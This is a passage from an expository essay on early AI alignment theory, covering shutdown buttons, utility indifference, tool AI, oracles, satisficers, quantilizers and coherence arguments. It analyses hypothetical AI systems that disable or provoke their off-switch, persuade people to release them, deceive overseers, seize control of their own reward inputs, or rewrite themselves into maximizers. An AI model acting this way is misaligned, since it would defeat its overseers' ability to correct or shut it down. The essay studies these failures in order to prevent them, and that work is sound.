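If shutdown is worth 10, the agent no longer has a motive to disable the button, but if it is worth 12, the agent has a motive to press the button at once. Yudkowsky's first attempt at a suspend button fails in this way. His robot gets 1 for suspending itself if someone presses the button and 1 for a full cauldron if no one does. Suspending itself is easier than making sure the cauldron stays full, so the robot does better by provoking its programmers into pressing the button.

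Any value for shutdown between 5 and 10 would also work in the example, but only because disabling the button lowers the agent's utility by 1. If the agent finds a way to disable it that loses only 0.1, shutdown has to be worth more than 9.5. The smaller the loss, the closer to 10 the value has to be. An ingenious agent will probably find ways to disable the button with little loss, so the designers need to get the value almost exactly right.

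A technique called utility indifference, which Soares and Fallenstein credit to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, calculates the number. It adds an amount θ to the value of shutdown, equal to the best expected utility the agent could get from its normal task minus the best it could get from the goal of shutting down:

θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_suspend]

In the example, θ is 10 − 0 = 10.

But removing the motive to disable the button does not create a motive to protect it. Suppose a wire in the button comes loose, and fixing it would reduce the agent's payoff by 0.1. If the agent leaves the wire loose, it will finish its task and get 10. If it fixes the wire, it will get 9.9 whether or not anyone presses the button. So it doesn't fix the wire. If cutting the wire happened to increase its payoff by 0.1, it would cut the wire.

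This happens because the chance *p* that someone presses the button does not affect the agent's expected utility, which is (1 − p) × 10 + p × 10 = 10 for every value of *p*. In the more general version on Yudkowsky's slides, the agent likewise behaves as if the probability of the button being on were zero. It may disconnect the button as useless, or build helpers that have no button.

In his third attempt, Yudkowsky looks for a policy that is the best available given the probability that someone presses the button under that same policy. Often no such policy exists. An amended version always has a solution, but the solutions are odd, and Yudkowsky told his audience the problem was still open.

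Shah's reconstruction fits MIRI's work on corrigibility well. An expected-utility maximizer need not be goal-directed, so designers might avoid goal-directedness by choosing just the right utility function. Shah noted that MIRI had taken this approach.

### Stable goals and unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky's last problem is about agents that rewrite themselves. He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi doesn't want murders to happen and knows what the pill does, so he refuses it. An agent with a utility function should refuse to change its goals for the same reason, but nobody had shown in detail how to build an agent that improves its own code while reliably keeping its goals.

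There were no such agents to study, so Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could write the program for one, given a computer with as much finite time and memory as they wanted. A program that plays noughts and crosses could check a proposed replacement by simulating every possible game. But this only works if the old program can simulate the new one completely, so the new one can't be smarter. Someone who could predict every move of a much better chess player would already be able to play that well. To approve a smarter replacement, the old program would have to trust it as people trust a chess computer, which they expect to win although they can't foresee its moves.

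The question about unlimited computing power was central to MIRI's method, and both the talk and the 2014 agenda explain it with the same piece of history. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right about the Turk, but he also thought that no machine could play chess, because the moves in a game do not follow from one another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end. Another 47 years passed before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

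Yudkowsky concluded that people who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are confused about the problem itself and need more than faster algorithms. He thought that most of AI alignment, the work of getting advanced AI to do what people intend, was still at that stage. Idealized proposals can also be easier to check, because they can be simple enough to write on a whiteboard, where a colleague can find the mistake. If a proposal is only a vague suggestion to combine several machine-learning methods, nobody can show that it won't work.

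This case for theory hardly depends on coherence theorems, because it would apply to any problem that people don't yet know how to state. One objection is that engineers often build things that work before anyone understands them. Soares and Fallenstein admit this, and insist that theory come first only where mistakes could kill people.

### The six topics of the 2014 agenda

MIRI's 2014 agenda divides its problems into six topics. The first four below make up highly reliable agent design, which aims to design agents that dependably pursue whatever goals they have.

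In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Marcus Hutter later extended the idea to an agent called AIXI, which also acts and collects rewards. Both are defined as separate from the world they learn about, while a real AI runs on hardware that is part of its world. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the corresponding ideal would be for an agent that is part of the world it is learning about.

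They also asked how a goal could survive a change in the agent's picture of the world. For example, a programmer might define diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms, and the agent might then adopt a physics in which atoms are not basic. They warned about an existing measure of machine intelligence based on Hutter's work. An agent that scored well on it would be very good at making its observations produce high rewards, so it would probably take control of its own inputs and ignore whatever the rewards were supposed to encourage.

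**Decision theory.** An agent that runs a fixed program will take only one action, so it is hard to define what "would happen" if it took another. The agenda illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. The copy will make the same choice, so both do better if the agent cooperates. An agent that reasons causally will still betray, because it cannot physically affect the copy and so treats the copy's choice as fixed. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues, among them Christiano and Yudkowsky, studied programs that can read each other's code and act on what they can prove about their opponent. They found programs that reliably cooperate with each other and that no opponent can exploit.

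The agenda included the problem of **logical uncertainty**, which is how an agent with limited computing power should assign probabilities to facts that it could in principle deduce. If a box contains a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes, standard probability theory can represent doubt about which machine is in the box. But it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball will go, however long that would take to work out.

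In 2016 MIRI's Scott Garrabrant found logical induction, which partly filled the gap Yudkowsky had admitted in the coherence argument, the lack of a theory of rationality for limited agents. In an online question-and-answer session that October, MIRI (2016) described it as a model of good reasoning about logical facts with limited computing resources. In some cases, agents that use it to model the world learn sensible beliefs about their own actions. Soares called it serious progress on two or perhaps three of MIRI's big open problems, but said it was not a tool for aligning AI systems and was not terribly useful by itself.

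The self-modification problem from the Stanford talk concerns how an agent can reason about a smarter successor. Results in mathematical logic from the 1930s show that a formal system becomes inconsistent if it assumes its own reasoning is sound. An agent therefore can't consistently argue that its successor's reasoning is sound because the successor reasons as it does and its own reasoning is sound. Logical induction offers a weaker kind of trust. An agent that uses it believes, roughly, that if its future self is confident of something, it is probably true.

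In the agenda's work on corrigibility, researchers asked how an agent could reason as if it might be flawed in dangerous ways, and so accept correction. Penalizing an agent for deceiving people looked hopeless, because the agent would have a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty didn't cover. Researchers were working on small versions of the problem, mainly the shutdown button, for which utility indifference was a partial solution.

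**Value specification.** Even a reliable and correctable agent needs a good goal, and nobody can write down everything that people care about. The agenda therefore included the problem of how a system could learn it from people. If programmers train a system on examples of happy people, the simplest pattern that fits may be human-shaped things with happy expressions, and the system might fill the world with smiling mechanical dolls. A system could also understand what the programmers meant and still not act on it, just as people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, yet use contraceptives. Soares and Fallenstein had no new result on this problem comparable to logical induction. They thought that inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2000 that infers a person's goals from their behaviour, was a good start.

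Outside experts disagreed about the value of this research. According to MIRI, Open Philanthropy's research advisers did not think logical uncertainty, decision theory or reasoning about successors was likely to matter for safety. Its reviewers were also unimpressed by early results that led to logical induction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the finished work was important. Soares attributed much of his disagreement with Christiano, one of the advisers, to the question of how hard it would be to align AI systems without a sound theory of how they carry out abstract reasoning.

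### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

By then MIRI had a research programme on learning systems as well. In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight problems:

- getting a system to notice when its training data leave the right answer open, and to ask
- getting a system to imitate people well at difficult tasks
- training a system to act in ways that help a human overseer judge its work
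- giving a system goals about the world and not about its own sensor readings
- teaching a system concepts that exclude strange borderline cases
- measuring side effects, so that a system can keep them small
- building systems that stop when they have done a job well enough
- removing a system's default reasons to deceive people or compete for resources

The agenda explains the first of these with a well-known parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did well only because the Soviet tanks had all been photographed on a sunny day and the American tanks on a cloudy one, so it had learned to measure brightness. A better system would have detected that it had never seen a Soviet tank under clouds and asked about one. Some existing methods did ask people to label uncertain cases, but they usually assumed either that the set of hypotheses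 was simple or that new cases would resemble the training data. The second assumption would fail if, for example, the Soviets learned about the network and disguised their tanks.

Several of the other problems had also appeared in the Stanford talk. The cauldron robot needed a measure of side effects, a way to stop pouring and a reason to leave its button alone, and the list includes all three as problems for learning systems. The standard of success was also much the same. Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still work for systems far more capable than existing ones, and they rejected any solution that depended on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. One guarantee they had in mind was that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

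Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the same year. They wanted to study practical safety problems in modern machine learning, so their paper was closer to the experiments of the time. Taylor and colleagues approved of that work and shared several of its topics, but they devoted more of their agenda to directions that hardly anyone had explored. MIRI was now working on machine learning, but mostly in theory and with much stronger systems in mind.

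In October 2016 MIRI was dividing its research time between the two agendas. Soares said this reflected new researchers' own views of the problem rather than a change of strategy. Jessica Taylor, who led the machine-learning work, gave several reasons for pursuing it. Hardly anyone was studying these topics, and if very capable AI arrived soon, others would have less time to take them up. Learning systems were also easy to think about because they were concrete. Her colleague Rob Bensinger added that researchers at OpenAI and Google had become more interested in long-term safety, which made having work in common with them more valuable.

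MIRI's next two researchers were to work mainly on agent foundations, and MIRI hoped the hires after them would join the machine-learning side. Taylor wrote that she would have found it hard to think about alignment at all without thinking about how people might use feedback to train learning systems to do good things.

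## Why designs that do not maximize were thought unpromising

MIRI's cauldron robot is dangerous because it looks for whichever action scores highest on a badly written goal. An obvious response is to build a system that doesn't maximize, such as one that only gives advice or one that stops once a job is done well enough. If such systems could provide the benefits of advanced AI, a theory of ideal maximizers would matter much less.

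Researchers proposed several such designs during this period. Critics raised four main objections to them:

- The system will turn into a maximizer, because it rewrites itself or because its owners change it.
- It will build maximizers, or tell people to build them, because they are good at getting things done.
- Rival systems that do maximize will outperform it, so people will abandon it.
- It will be too weak for the job that people need advanced AI to do.

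### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (May 2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. One of his main complaints was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. A tool and an agent can both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives, and leaves the decision to the user. A driver who dislikes the suggested route can change the settings and get another. The program doesn't choose what to display based on how it will affect the driver, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception.

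This tool still runs a maximizing search to find A, but Karnofsky argued that no single quantity governs everything the program does, including what it shows the user. He also made part of Shah's critique six years earlier, when he remarked that one could fit a utility function to any behaviour, including that of Google Maps.

Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software could run this way. Even Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with their scores. A very capable tool might help people work out how to build a safe agent and let them test a proposed goal before giving it to an agent. Karnofsky thought going straight to an agent was far worse. Even if 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked the argument that the agent's goal was safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90%.

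He had already heard three objections and answered each of them:

- **Self-improvement.** Some people expected a tool that rewrote its own code to end up as an agent. Karnofsky replied that programmers could run the process for a set number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. He also expected that any software able to improve itself so dramatically would already be a powerful tool.
- **Collecting data.** A tool may need more information, and gathering it means acting in the world. Karnofsky's tool would treat its data as fixed and recommend what to collect next. People could let it collect some kinds of data by itself once they had seen that its recommendations were sound.
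- **Competition.** Developers might build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore MIRI's theory of safe goals, because using it would slow the project down. The remedy would be security measures to stop such people.

His answer about competition is awkward for MIRI because its objection to tools also applies to MIRI's own research. A safe design of any kind is of little use if the people who build advanced AI first won't adopt it.

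Yudkowsky replied within a few months, arguing that tools would need much the same research as agents. He did not claim that tools were impossible or even the wrong choice. Both would have to model the world, find the user within that model and work out what the user wanted, and both could go wrong in similar ways. He would have recruited mostly the same team to build either.

He also thought that "just show people the plan" seemed less safe once someone tried to write it as a program. The program might pick whichever report will give the user the most accurate beliefs. One reader of the exchange imagined a patient asking such a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which makes the report accurate. If the program instead picks reports by how good the results are, it may lie to people when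 lying leads to better results.

The example applies only to a program that chooses its reports by their effects, and the program Karnofsky outlines does not. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a clear summary of a plan too complicated for anyone to follow. For example, Deep Blue's full reason for moving a pawn was a search through a vast number of possible continuations.

A tool for hard problems also could not simply score every option, as Karnofsky's outline seemed to require. People needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in 20 moves or fewer. Yudkowsky inferred that a tool that outdid humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write new programs, and so would be much less like Google Maps.

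Karnofsky then asked whether people could run an approximation of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, as a tool. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, by combining an enormous number of programs whose inner workings people can't understand, so nobody could ask it what a plan would do to the world. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't reason like a person either, yet engineers had given it a display that people understand. Neither could show whether engineers would manage the same for a far more capable system, and neither argument relied on coherence.

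### Question-answering oracles

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. MIRI's writers usually used the term for a kind of agent, though it sounds like a tool. They meant either an agent whose goal is to answer questions well or an agent with other goals that people keep in a sealed environment. The first might try to take over more computers to improve its answers, and the second might use its answers to persuade people to let it out.

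Karnofsky thought this did not undermine his proposal, and he looked for an argument that question-answering systems must have goals. The closest he found was Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, which argued that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think" because it has to choose what to learn, which ideas to pursue and which of countless possible answers to give. Karnofsky found this vague, since ordinary software already searches huge numbers of possibilities without having goals.

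Stuart Armstrong, whose utility indifference was MIRI's partial solution to the shutdown problem, later proposed a way to make an oracle of the first sort safer. A device would randomly erase some of the oracle's answers before anyone read them, and only the erased answers would count towards its score. The oracle would then gain nothing by using its answers to influence people. But the method works only for questions whose answers people can eventually check, and it doesn't stop people from acting on a dangerous answer.

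A later essay, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, illustrates this last problem with a story about a language model. The model has no memory between questions, no long-term plans and no wish to influence anything. Its owner asks for a way to get many paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would ask the model for a list of ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run all the code.

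In the essay's story, the owner reads the program and doesn't run it. If the owner had run it, copies of the program might have improved one another until they formed a powerful agent. The model was trained to give good answers, and a program that pursues the user's goal is a good answer, so the model could have led to such an agent without having that as a goal.

The argument requires only that agents are effective and that a system trained to be helpful will therefore suggest them, so the model need not be coherent. The runaway ending is speculation, and the essay acknowledges the most natural reply, that nothing in the model pushes the owner to run the code. The oracle's safety then depends on its users, who may be in a hurry.

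### Satisficers

A satisficer searches until it finds an option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people make decisions, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it for AI systems in 2014. Satisficing seems to solve the cauldron robot's problem, because a robot designed to accept a 99% chance of a full cauldron has no reason to keep pouring once it reaches that level.

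Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this would not last. His satisficer values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine units of expected utility. A 90% chance of ten paperclips is enough, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the satisficer can rewrite its own code, though, it has an easy way to reach almost any target, which is to become a maximizer:

E[U | a maximizer is in charge] ≥ E[U | a satisficer is in charge]

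A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes settles for less. If working out a good plan is hard and rewriting its own code is easy, the satisficer's simplest solution is to turn itself into a maximizer. Armstrong concluded that "we should assume satisficers are as likely to be as dangerous as maximisers".

One of his readers described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. The satisficer enters a game show with a target of nine paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and if it turns those down it gets ten. The satisficer knows that it would accept the nine, so it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips from the game, which is below its target. If it becomes a maximizer before the toss, it will turn down the nine and get ten, so it expects (8 + 10)/2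 = 9 and meets its target.

The example depends on the satisficer choosing one move at a time. If it could commit to a whole strategy in advance, it could plan to refuse the nine paperclips and remain a satisficer. Armstrong accepted this point but thought it made satisficers look even more like maximizers.

Other readers wanted to put the limit inside the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips would satisfy Armstrong's satisficer, because the expected number is ten, but it is worth almost nothing to an agent with the limit inside its utility function. That agent is still a maximizer, though, and it may go on counting its nine paperclips forever to be slightly more certain that they exist.

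Armstrong's inequality also implies only that becoming a maximizer is one way for a satisficer to meet its target, which is less than his title suggests. If buying ten paperclips from a shop would also meet the target, the satisficer has no preference between the two, and what it does depends on which option it happens to find first. Taylor and colleagues similarly argued in MIRI's machine-learning agenda that satisficing would work well if a system always found easy strategies before extreme ones, but that the definition does not guarantee this.

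### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, designed the quantilizer to fill this gap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the design. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives each available action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution.

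Suppose *q* is 10% and the base distribution gives each of 1,000 actions a probability of 0.001. The quantilizer chooses at random from the best 100, so each of those has a probability of 0.01 and the rest have none. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

This limits the harm the quantilizer can do, even if its utility function leaves out something important. Let c(a) be the damage from action *a*, which is never negative and which the designers may know nothing about. Let γ(a) be the action's base probability and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Because Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q,

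E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ γ(a)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_γ[c]

The expected damage is at most 10 times what the base distribution would cause when *q* is 10%, and at most 100 times when *q* is 1%.

Suppose that only one of the 1,000 actions is harmful, and that it does a million units of damage. It also scores highest on the utility function, perhaps because it cures cancer by giving patients another fatal disease.

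| How the system chooses | Chance of the harmful action | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the base distribution | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10% quantilizer | 1% | 10,000 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 1,000,000 |

This works even if the designers do not foresee the harmful action, as long as it is rare in the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that people may forget to put some possible failures into a reward function, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, Taylor's most important result was a proof that no other method gets more utility for the same worst-case expected cost when designers know only that the base distribution has a limited expected cost.

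MIRI also uses the bound to address the worry that an agent that does not maximize will build one that does. A satisficer might delegate its job to a maximizer because that is an easy way to reach its target. For a quantilizer, the bound limits delegation like any other action. If people would delegate this way once in 1,000 times, a 10% quantilizer does so at most once in 100. This answer is weaker if the base distribution comes from programmers who often hand jobs to automated optimizers.

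The bound offers little reassurance when harmful actions are common. If 50 of the 1,000 actions are harmful and all 50 score well enough to reach the top 100, the quantilizer picks a harmful action half the time. This still satisfies the bound, since 50% is ten times the base rate of 5%.

Repeated decisions cause further trouble. A 1% chance of disaster per decision becomes a 63% chance over 100 independent decisions, compared with under 10% for the base distribution. The risk can grow faster when harm takes several steps. If it requires a sequence of three unusual actions, each with a base probability of 0.001, a quantilizer that chooses each step separately can make the sequence 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Choosing a whole plan at once restores the tenfold limit. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later extended the method to sequences of decisions, on the assumption that the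 costs are independent, and gave an efficient algorithm.

The same limit applies to good actions. On average, a 10% quantilizer's choice ranks in about the top 5% of the base distribution, roughly level with the best of twenty human attempts. That is useful for many jobs. But if only one human action in a million would solve some scientific problem, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking it. Designers could make that action more likely by lowering *q* to one in a million, but this would weaken the safety guarantee by raising the limit on damage to a million times the base level.

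### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed another design in his essay *Approval-directed agents* (2014). The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible next action after thinking about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimated rating.

An approval-directed agent maximizes the predicted rating of its next action, not an outcome in the world. The cauldron robot had a motive to disable its suspend button, but an approval-directed agent disables the button only if it predicts that the overseer would approve, and an overseer who wants a working button wouldn't. Designers also don't have to write down a complete goal in advance, because the overseer can judge each new situation as it arises.

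The coherence argument has little force against this design. An agent that follows an overseer's judgement could pay for three taxi rides that leave it back where it started, in Berkeley, if the overseer approved each one. That would waste the overseer's money, and the overseer would probably notice and stop approving the rides. This correction would make the agent's behaviour more consistent without giving it a goal of its own.

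Critics worried more about whether an approval-directed agent would be capable enough. If an overseer can't tell a brilliant move from a foolish one, the agent has no reason to make the brilliant one. Christiano proposed letting the overseer use AI assistants, so that a person with help from today's agents could judge the actions of a slightly more capable one, and so on. It was unclear whether mistakes would build up from one agent to the next. Another worry was that predicting an overseer's opinion well might take a powerful search inside the agent, a search that could have goals of its own. Christiano hoped to make the agent's inner parts approval-directed too, but this was still a research plan.

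### Bounded AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone would need a single, general agent. He expected people to build many AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might design proteins and another check the designs. Developing new AI would itself become a set of services, so AI could improve very quickly without any one system rewriting itself. Together, the services could do everything people hoped a superintelligence would do.

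Drexler thought AI development already worked this way. People could compare the work of competing services before acting on it, and a service that translates documents doesn't need a ten-year plan. A collection of services is also not automatically a maximizer, just as a city full of businesses has no single goal.

The usual objection was that one integrated agent would be faster and cheaper than a set of services with people passing work between them. Drexler replied that services could coordinate other services too, and he did not think people would give up control of the larger goals just to save time. This is mainly a disagreement about costs and what customers want, which mathematics can't resolve. His report also came too late to affect MIRI's choice of research, although he had been discussing similar ideas for years.

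### Were these designs dismissed?

Some writers rejected whole classes of alternatives. Armstrong, for example, warned about satisficers in 2011. *Optimality is the tiger* goes further and predicts that "all models are going to kill you with agents", whatever kind of system they start as. In 2012, tools were more neglected than rejected. Karnofsky found almost no public arguments against them. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, thought the complaint was mistaken but agreed that the institute had not answered it clearly in writing.

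MIRI's later work suggests that it had not dismissed designs that do not maximize. It employed Taylor while she developed quantilizers, promoted the result, and pursued the same aim in its 2016 agenda under the name "mild optimization". Taylor and colleagues looked for precedents in ordinary software, such as chess programs that search less deeply so that people can enjoy playing them. They thought many existing AI systems were mild only because they were weak, and that nobody yet had a good way to measure how hard a system was optimizing.

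Armstrong also kept working on satisficers. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Satisficer*, lists two by him from 11 March 2015, *Defining a limited satisficer* and *Creating a satisficer*. Yudkowsky wrote about AI systems that would carry out limited tasks for their operators, and in his caveats on Arbital he also allowed for incoherent designs.

MIRI's researchers therefore took several of these designs seriously, but mostly as additions to a theory of agents rather than substitutes for one. Their reason, which Yudkowsky gave in his reply to Karnofsky, was that if a tool needs the same understanding of goals and world models as an agent, people still need the theory to build it. Karnofsky answered that people could learn most of what they needed by building tools and experimenting with them.

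### What the objections rest on

Of the four objections, only the claim that a system will turn into a maximizer draws directly on the coherence argument, and it doesn't do so in every case. A quantilizer is the clearest test. Suppose its best available action scores 100 on its utility function and its top 100 actions average 80. Choosing at random from those 100 wastes an average of 20 points by that function's standard, and a process that removes waste would turn the quantilizer into a maximizer.

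But Taylor added the randomness because the function leaves out things that people care about. The owners may think the added safety is worth losing 20 points. The coherence argument gives reason to expect a change only if whatever corrects the system follows the written goal rather than the owners' wishes. An agent that rewrites itself to score better might follow the written goal, and so might a company that judges its engineers by the score. A quantilizer that chose its own modifications by quantilizing would have no special drive to become a maximizer.

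The argument applies less directly to tools, because a program that only displays plans has no preferences about its own code. If such a program becomes an agent, it will probably be because its owners are tired of approving every step. Yudkowsky observed in 2012 that much software already acted without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders far too quickly for a person to approve.

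Gwern Branwen developed this into a full case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents would win commercially because they don't have to wait for people, and that they would learn better because they can choose the data and experiments that teach them what they most need to know. Both claims are about economics and engineering, so they would also hold for an agent with the inconsistent preferences of the Allais paradox, as long as it was faster than people using a tool.

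The worry about building maximizers assumes only that maximizers, or goal-directed agents of some kind, are an effective way to get things done. Whether a design is too weak depends on the job. A quantilizer that works as well as the best of twenty engineers could be very valuable to a company but useless for stopping a superintelligence that someone else had recklessly built, which was the kind of job MIRI had in mind.

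## Do the theorems support the prediction?

Yudkowsky's prediction combines a mathematical claim, that an agent wastes something unless it maximizes expected utility, with an empirical claim, that strong optimization removes the waste. Most of the caveats he gave on Arbital concern the empirical claim. Three later critics criticized the mathematical one. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that maximizing expected utility is consistent with any behaviour. Richard Ngo argued in 2019 that nobody had a workable definition of coherence for a real agent acting over time. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the coherence theorems do not exist.

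### A robot that twitches at random

The main example in Shah's post, now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose a list of random numbers controls its motors, and the first three entries make it twitch left, right and right.

Shah's function U(h, a) gives the robot a point whenever it does what its policy prescribes, so the robot scores three. The other seven possible sequences would all score less (twitching right three times, for example, would score two), so the robot maximizes this function.

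A person learns nothing new about the robot by writing down the function, because doing so requires the list of random numbers, which is already enough to predict every twitch.

The robot also doesn't behave like the agents people worry about. A robot with the goal of twitching as much as possible might secure its power supply and stop people from switching it off, but this one does nothing when its battery runs low. If it breaks down, the same construction yields a utility function that ranks breaking down at that exact moment highest.

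The construction needs a small correction if the robot can break early, as one of the researchers behind an earlier version pointed out in the comments. Suppose the robot's third twitch will break it, while a different third twitch would let it run for ten steps in total. The robot earns 3 points by following its policy, but it would earn 2 + 0 + 7 = 9 by departing from the policy only at the third step, so it is not maximizing its points. Awarding no points after the first departure fixes this by reducing the 9 to 2. Shah agreed and explained that he had assumed the robot runs forever.

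The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem permits this because it doesn't specify what the outcomes are. Shah treats whole histories of the world as outcomes. Only one history ever happens, so no observer can see the robot make two conflicting choices.

Shah later gave another argument that the theorem implies little about danger. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should still be dangerous in a world where it can predict everything with certainty. But that world has no real lotteries, so the only axiom that still constrains the AI's preferences much is transitivity, which requires it to prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. Few people would expect a machine to take over the world merely because its preferences meet that requirement.

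He suggested thinking of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairs to choose between. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten replaces the list of 45. Lotteries over the ten outcomes create infinitely many more choices, and the theorem shows that ten numbers are still enough to describe them all, but it doesn't restrict what those numbers are.

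Advanced AI could still have goals. Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, and he later became more confident of this as deep reinforcement learning began to look like a plausible route to powerful AI. He objected only to inferring goals from intelligence alone. A twitching robot could contain an excellent model of the world that wasn't connected to its motors. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but this is a fact about people that no theorem about preferences implies.

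The same gap affects the warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. Suppose a function gives every history either 1 or 0, and its designer mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst result of the error is a stubbed toe. The warning applies to functions that are wrong about something broad, such as what makes people's lives go well, and those functions already describe an agent with a goal.

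### Attempts to exclude the twitching robot

Several replies accept Shah's construction and look for a reason to set such cases aside. The *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes calling a system goal-directed if treating it as a maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. The twitching robot fails this test. One computer program could predict it by printing "twitch" again and again. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible twitch and choose the one with the highest utility, but it would be much longer and no more accurate. For a chess program, however, asking which move is likely to win is often the best available way to predict what it will play.

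Shah replied that if people use the test to argue for danger, it will count harmless machines as dangerous too. Some of his relatives can best predict their laptops by imagining that the machines are pursuing goals, but the laptops aren't going to take over the world. Another reader objected that to find out whether an unfamiliar AI passes the test, someone has to compare its behaviour with a maximizer's, and by then they could simply check whether it deceives people.

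The researcher who had repaired the construction suggested that physics might exclude most of the strange policies. A robot that chooses between two twitches 1,000 times has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible histories. It could not store a separate random choice for each, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine therefore needs a compact rule, such as pursuing an outcome. Shah answered that a random number generator is compact too.

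Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked what most goals would lead an agent to do. Suppose an agent is at a junction where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to a choice of three. If each of the four states has a random value drawn in the same way, the best one is on the right three times out of four. Turner proved more general results of this kind, in which most goals favour keeping options open. The twitching robot is then an exception, because its utility function is very unusual. Turner acknowledged that developers don't draw goals at random, but he thought the results still revealed a real pressure toward keeping options open.

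The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. She read Yudkowsky as starting with an agent that is already goal-directed and arguing that expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. She accepted that this conclusion is nearly empty without further assumptions, and her own model of learning agents did not look much like expected-utility maximization. She concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions than the von Neumann-Morgenstern ones.

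Kosoy also wanted to keep studying goal-directed agents because she expected people to need them. Protecting the world from somebody else's dangerous AI would take long-term planning in the physical world, which is close to what "goal-directed" means. Shah answered that planning doesn't have to involve seeking resources, and gave Google Maps as an example. Kosoy replied that Google Maps plans only within a map that people have given it, while an agent that learned about the whole world for itself would discover that resources are useful.

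On her reading, the mathematics is sound but doesn't support the prediction, because an argument that assumes a goal-directed agent can't also be a reason to expect one.

### States and histories

Ngo thought Shah was broadly right and tried to find a definition of coherence that would rule out some behaviour. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment between lotteries with known probabilities, and the agent never faces most of the choices they cover. Yudkowsky's prediction is about behaviour that people could watch over a long period, from an agent that has to estimate the probabilities itself. To apply the axioms to that behaviour, someone has to decide what counts as an outcome.

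One option is to treat each momentary state of the world as an outcome. The taxi passenger who pays $150 to go round in a circle is then incoherent, as Yudkowsky intended. But this definition also excludes many sensible goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. A snapshot of the world in year 600 may not show whether anyone read it in year 200, because the records could be lost or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied to play only the last note and falsely remember the rest. Most people care about how they act as well as the result, for example when they keep a promise. Drexler's AI services, with their limits on time and resources, don't fit this definition either.

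The other option is to treat the whole history of the world as the outcome. This fits the author and the musician, but it also fits a passenger who likes going round in circles. Any sequence of actions is best according to some preference over histories, so no behaviour could count as incoherent. No theorem requires an agent to care about states rather than histories, and Ngo thought people were better described as caring about histories.

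Even the definition based on states turns out to exclude very little, for three reasons:

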